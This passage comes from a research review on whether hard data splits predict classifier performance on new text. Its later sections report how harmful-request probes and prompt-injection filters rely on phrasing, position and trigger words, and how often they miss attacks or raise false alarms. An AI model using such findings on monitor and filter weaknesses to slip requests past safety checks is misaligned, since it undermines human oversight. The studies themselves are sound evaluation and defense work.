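Repairing the split also changed which model scored higher. On the random split of the Washington data, a program that copies the code of the most similar training purchase scored 87.5%, and DistilBERT scored 87.1%. When identical descriptions were kept together, DistilBERT scored 83.0% and the copying program scored 79.5%.

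### Do hard splits predict scores on new text?

Søgaard and colleagues made the most direct comparison. For each of seven tasks, they tested a model on several splits and then on new samples from similar sources, which a user would expect it to handle. The new samples included news from another agency and headlines from a later year. Here are the results for six of the tasks, on the error-reduction scale introduced earlier, where higher is better:

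| Task | Random | Length | Wasserstein | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word classification | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news headlines | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

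For the seventh task, estimating translation quality, the measure was instead the size of the error, which was 0.626 on the random split, 0.711 on the Wasserstein split and 0.767 on the new samples.

Across all seven tasks, the mean squared error between the score on each split and the score on new samples was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length splits and 0.011 for Wasserstein splits. More than half of each figure comes from the task of detecting swapped words, but the splits rank in the same order without it.

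The hard splits were therefore better predictors on average, but they still often overestimated performance on new samples. The Wasserstein splits did so in four of the seven tasks, and the length splits in five. On news headlines, the most typical text classification task of the seven, the length split was easier than the random one, perhaps because a longer headline contains more evidence.

In two tasks, they also tried moving every sentence that contained one of the dataset's rarest words into the test set. This is their closest method to a keyword split, though a rare word may not indicate a class. In word classification, it gave 0.339, much closer to the 0.279 on new samples than the random split was. In detecting swapped words, it gave 0.731, far above the 0.450 on new samples.

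Some of the loss on new samples came from changes over time. When the headline-writing model trained on news from 1994 to 1998 instead of 1999 to 2003, it lost about half of its advantage over copying the first sentence of each 2004 article. One cause was that "US" was gradually replacing "U.S." in headlines. A lexicon-disjoint split simulates this kind of vocabulary change, but only for the phrases on its list, and it makes them disappear all at once.

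Züfle and colleagues, by contrast, write that their own splits probably underestimate real performance, and they advise against using them to predict it. New posts will rarely all come from a region that the training set lacks.

### When random splits predict better

In *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, Liu and Dorr (2024) found a case where random splits did better. The task was to divide words into meaningful parts, such as "avocado" and "s", in 19 languages. They set aside 10% to 50% of each dataset as a new sample. They then divided the rest into training and test sets, either at random or with a large Wasserstein distance between the word parts in the two sets, and tested four models.

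When the new sample was random, scores on the random splits matched scores on the new words almost exactly. The best model had an F1 of 0.80 on both. This is expected because a random sample of the same dataset is just another random test set. With the Wasserstein split, the model scored 0.76 on the test set and 0.79 on the new words, so the hard split underestimated performance.

Liu and Dorr then repeated the experiment with new samples chosen to be as different as possible from the remaining data. Random splits now overestimated F1 by 0.15 on average, and the hard Wasserstein splits overestimated it by 0.09.

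However, random splits were slightly better for choosing between models, as distinct from predicting their scores. Even with the unusual new samples, the four models ranked in the same order on the test set and the new sample in 78.7% of cases with random splits, against 75.8% with Wasserstein splits. Models trained on the random splits also scored higher on the new words. A hard split removes a whole region from the training set, so a model intended for use should be trained on all the data after testing.

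These results suggest that a split predicts performance well when its test texts differ from the training texts in roughly the way future texts will. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluation in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* and reached a similar view. They see no single right choice between random and deliberately difficult tests, and advise choosing a split to suit the purpose of the evaluation.

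Gupta's study includes a small example from actual use. His company's purchasing software first looks for an exact match among purchases that already have a code, and uses its model only when it finds none. Human reviewers accepted 32.4% of 1,084 suggestions from the model. On new descriptions in the Californian test, the best simple classifier had scored 31.9%, and a program that looks up the most similar description had scored 34.8%. The same classifier scored 40.8% on the repaired split. That would have been too high an estimate, because the repaired split also contains common purchases that the software would usually match without the model.

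The agreement is encouraging but may be partly due to chance. The software used different codes from the benchmark, the data covered one month, and acceptance rates at the three organisations differed by about nine points. Gupta founded the company, and no independent party checked the figures.

### What this means for keyword splits

The closest available test of a vocabulary split uses word pairs. Vu and Shwartz compared separate vocabularies with a test on a new subject area, in which they held out one area at a time and trained on the others. Two of their datasets had subject labels: BLESS, with 17 areas, and K&H+N, with only three. The table gives the F1 of the best basic method in each setting:

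| Dataset and type of classifier | Random split | Separate vocabularies | New subject area |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS, linear | 83.8 | 70.6 | 69.9 |
| BLESS, non-linear | 94.0 | 63.0 | 78.7 |
| K&H+N, linear | 95.4 | 74.0 | 38.6 |
| K&H+N, non-linear | 98.6 | 82.0 | 44.7 |

The vocabulary split predicted the new-area score almost exactly for linear classifiers on BLESS. It underestimated that score by 15.7 points for non-linear classifiers on BLESS, and overestimated it by more than 35 points for both types on K&H+N. Vu and Shwartz suspect that the K&H+N scores were so low because its areas and relations are very uneven, and many of the classifiers gave every pair the same label. The vocabulary split was closer than the random split to the new-area score in three of the four cases. The exception was non-linear classifiers on BLESS, where the random split overestimated the score by 15.3 points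 and was about as far off as the vocabulary split.

A lexicon-disjoint split of documents might do better or worse than this, since most of the test vocabulary also appears in the training set. Its score and the random-split score are not reliable lower and upper limits for performance on new text. For the BiLSTM on scientific abstracts, those limits would be 46.5% and 67.8% accuracy, but the score on new text could fall outside them. In the task of detecting swapped words, the score on new samples was far below the score on every split.

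Scientific abstracts would be good for testing the prediction because they have dates. A researcher could build both splits from papers published up to a given year, then test the same classifiers on papers from each later year. New terms should make up only a small part of the next year's papers, so accuracy would probably start near the random-split score. If it then fell towards the lexicon-disjoint score as the field's vocabulary changed, the split would have some value as a forecast. The researcher would also need to check accuracy on later papers that use only established terms, since changes in subjects and writing habits could also lower accuracy.

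## Do classifiers built on language models still rely on keywords?

Many classifiers built on language models still rely on keywords, but how much varies widely between models. The evidence is indirect, because no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a fine-tuned or prompted language model on a lexicon-disjoint split of documents, though such a test may exist under another name. The closest studies split the training and test data by something else, such as verbs, topics or whole datasets, or change the words in the test texts.

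### Tests with new words

The closest match is an experiment in *RankAlign*, which tests Gemma 2, a small language model, on word pairs such as "poodle" and "mammal". It asks the model whether a poodle is a mammal, and also measures how likely the model is to continue "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". The score is the correlation between the two results over many pairs, so 1 means perfect agreement.

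| Split | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | RankAlign training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.764 | 0.867 | 0.942 |
| No shared broader terms | 0.818 | 0.850 | 0.923 |
| No shared words | 0.759 | 0.822 | 0.933 |

The first column gives the model's score on each test set before it trained on any of these pairs, a baseline that accounts for differences in difficulty. RankAlign training raised the score by 0.178 on the random split and by 0.174 when the training and test sets shared no words, so almost all of the benefit carried over to new words. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 0.103 and 0.063, losing about two fifths of its benefit. Both methods gained less when only the broader terms were new (0.105 and 0.032), perhaps because the untrained model already did better on those pairs. However, the score measures how well the model's answers agree with each other, so a higher score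 doesn't necessarily mean they are more accurate.

In *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) used separate sets of verbs for the training and test sentences of each construction, a sentence pattern that carries a meaning of its own. In "She hammered the metal flat", for example, the pattern indicates that the hammering made the metal flat. The models had to decide whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither.

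Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 from 57% to 66% and that of a Mistral model from 49% to 63%, so the models had learned something that worked with new verbs. But a second test included sentences with the same pattern and a different meaning, such as "A famous emperor buried scholars alive", where the burying did not make the scholars alive. On that test, Llama improved only from 33% to 39% and Mistral from 36% to 37%, while guessing gets 33% and people score 83%. The experiment had no random split for comparison, so it doesn't give an accuracy gap.

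*Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025) describes a classifier built on BioBERT, a biomedical version of BERT, that sorted texts into four classes: scientific, everyday, disinformative and "alternative scientific". The researchers then added test texts on three topics that the training data did not cover: climate change, pandemics and urine. F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.75 for everyday texts and from 0.89 to 0.83 for disinformation, but rose from 0.84 to 0.96 for alternative science and from 0.98 to 0.99 for science, so the average hardly changed. However, words such as "pandemics" don't indicate which class a text belongs to, and the new texts came from familiar sources, so the classifier could still use each source's habitual wording.

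### When sentence structure is the shortcut

Experiments with probes show why separating training keywords from test keywords may not be enough. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the activations of seven language models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% when the test requests came from the same datasets as the training requests.

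The probes missed most of the harmful requests in two new datasets, detecting 0% to 31% of those in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench. They correctly labelled 79% to 95% of the harmless requests in a third dataset, so they were labelling most requests harmless. Probes on larger models were no more reliable. For example, with Llama 3.1, the better of two probes detected 29% of the HarmBench requests when the model had 8 billion parameters and 13% when it had 70 billion.

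Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers on n-grams from the same datasets. The classifiers' accuracy on familiar datasets ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and was mostly above 0.95. This shows that a classifier can do well on these datasets using surface wording alone, but not that the probes used the same wording.

The next experiment tested that more directly. GPT-4o rewrote the harmful requests to make them harmless while keeping their grammar and length. For instance, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that had learned to detect the word "bomb" should have classified the new version as harmless, but the probes classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten requests as harmless.

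GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to change their structure as well. The table gives the percentage that the probes correctly recognised as harmless before and after paraphrasing:

| Language model | Requests based on AdvBench | Requests based on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 24.4 → 82.7 | 24.5 → 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 20.6 → 96.0 | 21.0 → 98.0 |
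| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 26.4 → 99.8 | 36.5 → 100.0 |

The requests were harmless both times, so the probes had been reacting largely to the phrasing. Paraphrasing also changes some words, so structure may not explain the whole difference.

A lexicon-disjoint split would probably miss a shortcut based on the length and phrasing of requests. Suppose most harmful requests in a dataset are short "how to" questions and most harmless ones are longer instructions. A researcher could put the requests about bombs in the training set and those about poisons in the test set. A probe that had learned only to recognise short "how to" questions would be about equally accurate on both sets, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it recognises harm.

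The 2018 method might catch part of the pattern, because its keywords can be up to five words long and "how to make a" could be one of them. But if most harmful requests contained that phrase, they would all fall into one connected component, and the researcher would have to drop the phrase to get a usable split. A structure with no fixed wording, such as a short question without background, would never appear on the keyword list. A researcher needs test texts that have the structure of one class and the meaning of another, like the rewritten requests, to detect this kind of shortcut.

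Position in a text can be a shortcut too. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless exam questions in each prompt and tested language models that had extra training to resist prompt injection. One such training method raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 0.5% to 6% for the first question and from 4% to 90% for the second, probably because injected instructions often come late in the training prompts. Splitting the data by keyword would leave that pattern in both the training and test sets.

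### Holding out whole datasets

A stricter test is to hold out all the data from one source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, a mix of harmful requests, prompt attacks and harmless prompts. He trained linear probes on 17 of the datasets, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

He measured the results by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For Llama 3.1, AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. The probe ranked about 1 pair in 250 in the wrong order in the first test and about 1 in 11 in the second. Across four language models, AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

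One explanation is that a probe can recognise the dataset instead of the attack. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. In those 11, the source alone determines the label. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the model's activations with up to 96.6% accuracy. But single-class datasets don't explain the whole gap between the two tests, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contained a real mixture of both classes.

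Part of the fall in AUC may come from Fomin pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes. If one probe gives higher scores overall than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. The accuracy results avoid this problem. On six datasets with official test sets, accuracy was 1 to 25 points lower when the probe had not trained on that dataset.

Fomin also looked for the features responsible. Let w be a feature's weight in the full probe and w(i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is then

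r = lowest value of w(i) / w over all datasets i

A value near 1 means the feature is useful whichever dataset is left out, and a value near or below zero means its usefulness depends on one dataset. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. The same check would work for keywords in product reviews from several shops. "Awful" should keep its weight whichever shop is left out, but a word from one shop's standard review form should lose weight when that shop is left out.

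A held-out dataset can differ from the training data in vocabulary, subject, format and structure at once. Testing on it gives a better idea of how a probe will do on a new source than a lexicon-disjoint split can, but it doesn't show how much of the drop in performance comes from keywords.

### A news corpus with a thousand words removed

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines whole documents, which makes it more relevant to ordinary text classification. Verma used a popular collection of real and fake news. The real articles all come from Reuters and the fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged, so the labels also separate two styles of publishing.

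After he removed duplicates and the name "Reuters", logistic regression still had an F1 of 0.981. Deleting its 100 most influential words from the vocabulary lowered F1 to 0.960, and deleting the top 1,000 lowered it to 0.926. The deleted words included "said", "video" and the names of weekdays. Much of the evidence was therefore general writing style, spread over a very large number of words. A lexicon-disjoint split of these articles might produce only a small gap, even though the classifier had learned nothing about whether a story was true.

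Verma then tested DistilBERT on new topics and compared it with a linear bag-of-words model that used the same articles and splits. Average precision measures how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The F1 figures are for test sets with the same share of fake articles.

| Model | Average precision, random split → new topics | F1, random split → new topics |
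|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.9995 → 0.948 | 0.991 → 0.943 |
| DistilBERT | 1.000 → 0.871 | 0.999 → 0.689 |

DistilBERT did slightly better than the linear model on the random split and much worse on new topics. Its best average precision on new topics in five training runs was 0.923, still below the linear model's. Its F1 on the validation set was 0.9995, which did not reveal the problem because the validation articles came from the training topics.

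Verma also tested both models on LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements. The linear model had an AUC of 0.56 and DistilBERT 0.57, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Both models were less accurate than labelling every statement true. LIAR statements average 18 words and the news articles about 415, so differences in length and format may explain some of this failure.

These results show that a pretrained model can depend more on the peculiarities of its training data than a simpler model does. But they come from one unusual corpus and one small language model, so they don't show that larger models would fail in the same way. The new topics also came from different sections of the news sites, so the results don't show that keywords caused the failure.

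### Two kinds of keyword error

A classifier that relies on keywords can miss a class because the usual keywords are absent, or wrongly assign a class because one of its keywords is present. A lexicon-disjoint split is designed to test for the first error. Testing for the second requires texts that contain a keyword for one class but belong to another.

A classifier can flag harmless requests that contain a keyword without also missing harmful requests that use unfamiliar words, and vice versa. For example, a safety filter might recognise every harmful request, however it is worded, but also flag anything containing "kill". It would miss no harmful requests on a lexicon-disjoint test, yet it would block someone who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Another filter might never flag a harmless request but miss every harmful one that uses unfamiliar words.

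The question about Python comes from XSTest, a set of test prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words. Wang and colleagues report that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of these harmless questions. Keywords may not be the only cause, since "How to kill a Python process" has the same structure as many harmful requests. The earlier experiment showed that structure alone can trigger these probes.

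NotInject does the same job for prompt injection. Li and Liu created it alongside their *InjecGuard* filter, and its harmless prompts contain one, two or three words that are common in attacks. Li, Yu and colleagues tested five filters on 113 prompts with three such words each, then removed the words and tested again. These are the percentages of harmless prompts that each filter wrongly flagged:

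| Filter | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

The last column matters most for judging keyword reliance. Lakera Guard's flag rate was 49 points higher on the trigger-word prompts than on the ordinary ones, but removing the trigger words lowered it by only about 11 points, so most of the difference must come from something else in the prompts. Removing the words lowered ProtectAI v2's rate by 30 points, which accounts for most of the difference between its rates on the two sets of prompts. Deepset flagged nearly every prompt with or without the trigger words.

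False alarms were much rarer in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight filters on NotInject. On prompts with three trigger words, the false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 10.6%. Granite Guardian had the highest rate, but it flagged only 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word. The five filters in the table look for prompt injection, whereas these eight look for harmful content in general, such as violence or hate speech, so the words in NotInject are less likely to be keywords for them.

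PHTest suits such filters better. It contains harmless prompts that look unsafe, like "how to kill a mosquito". Across 13 filters, the share of these prompts correctly passed ranged from 28% for a small version of Granite Guardian to 98% for the largest ShieldGemma. The gap can be large even within one family, since a larger Granite Guardian passed 73%.

A filter can also avoid false alarms by rarely flagging anything. The ShieldGemma model that passed 98% of the harmless prompts had an average F1 of only 36 out of 100 on six datasets that included harmful texts. WildGuard passed 77% of the prompts and had an average F1 of 85. Researchers therefore need to report a filter's false-alarm rate together with the share of harmful texts it catches.

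Lek and colleagues' own filter, LLaDA-Guard, passed 88% of the PHTest prompts and had the highest average F1, just ahead of WildGuard. Most filters read a text and predict a label. LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how probable the text would be under each label:

score = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe)

LLaDA-Guard flags a text if its score is above zero. Naive Bayes compares classes in a similar way, but it treats words as independent, while LLaDA-Guard estimates each hidden word from the words around it. Lek and colleagues argue that the filter depends less on a few alarming words because it has to account for every word.

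Their results only partly support this. When they used the same trained model to predict the label directly, average F1 on five datasets fell by about 4 points, to 79.2. But on the XSTest prompts, where alarming words are the main difficulty, F1 fell only from 88.8 to 88.6. They don't report this comparison for PHTest or NotInject, so the low false-alarm rates there could come from the training data or the underlying model.

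### Do language models need the nouns?

Two papers from June 2026 examine more generally how particular words influence language models. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal representations of three sentences at a time: an original, a paraphrase, and a sentence that shared many words with the original but had a different meaning. A model passed if its representations of the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to its representation of the third sentence.

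Failures occurred at every depth of the models, though less often in later layers. Even models trained specifically to represent meaning had trouble when only a colour, a size or the relation between two objects changed. Systems that classify a text by finding similar ones, and splits that group texts by their representations, may therefore be matching words more than meaning. The problem matters less for a fine-tuned classifier, which can learn to ignore some differences between representations and give more weight to others.

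Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, replaced words with placeholders in questions about cause and effect. In CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions, "smoking" became X1 and "cancer" became X2, but the text kept all the probabilities needed to work out the answer. On questions about the effect of an intervention, the average accuracy of five smaller models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the models lost most of their advantage over guessing. For nine larger models, with 70 to 671 billion parameters, the average drop was 6.7 points.

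Some CLadder questions use made-up words instead of "smoking" and "cancer". Replacing the made-up words with placeholders made almost no difference to the five smaller models, which suggests that the placeholders themselves were not confusing. When the questions used the real words, these models had apparently relied on what they knew about smoking and cancer in place of some of the reasoning.

The drops were much larger on two multiple-choice datasets, at 29.6 points on CRASS and 18.0 on e-CARE for the nine larger models. But these results are weak evidence of a shortcut, because Yu and Zhou replaced every noun, which often removes information needed to answer the question. If "The boy dropped the glass" becomes "The X1 dropped the X2", nobody can tell whether anything broke.

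None of these questions tests text classification, and the nine larger models were no longer among the strongest by the end of 2026. Replacing nouns would also affect some classifiers differently from others. A film review would keep the adjectives "awful" and "fantastic", while an abstract on computer vision would lose "image", "camera" and most of its technical terms. A large drop in a topic classifier's performance would be hard to interpret, because those nouns often name the paper's subject.
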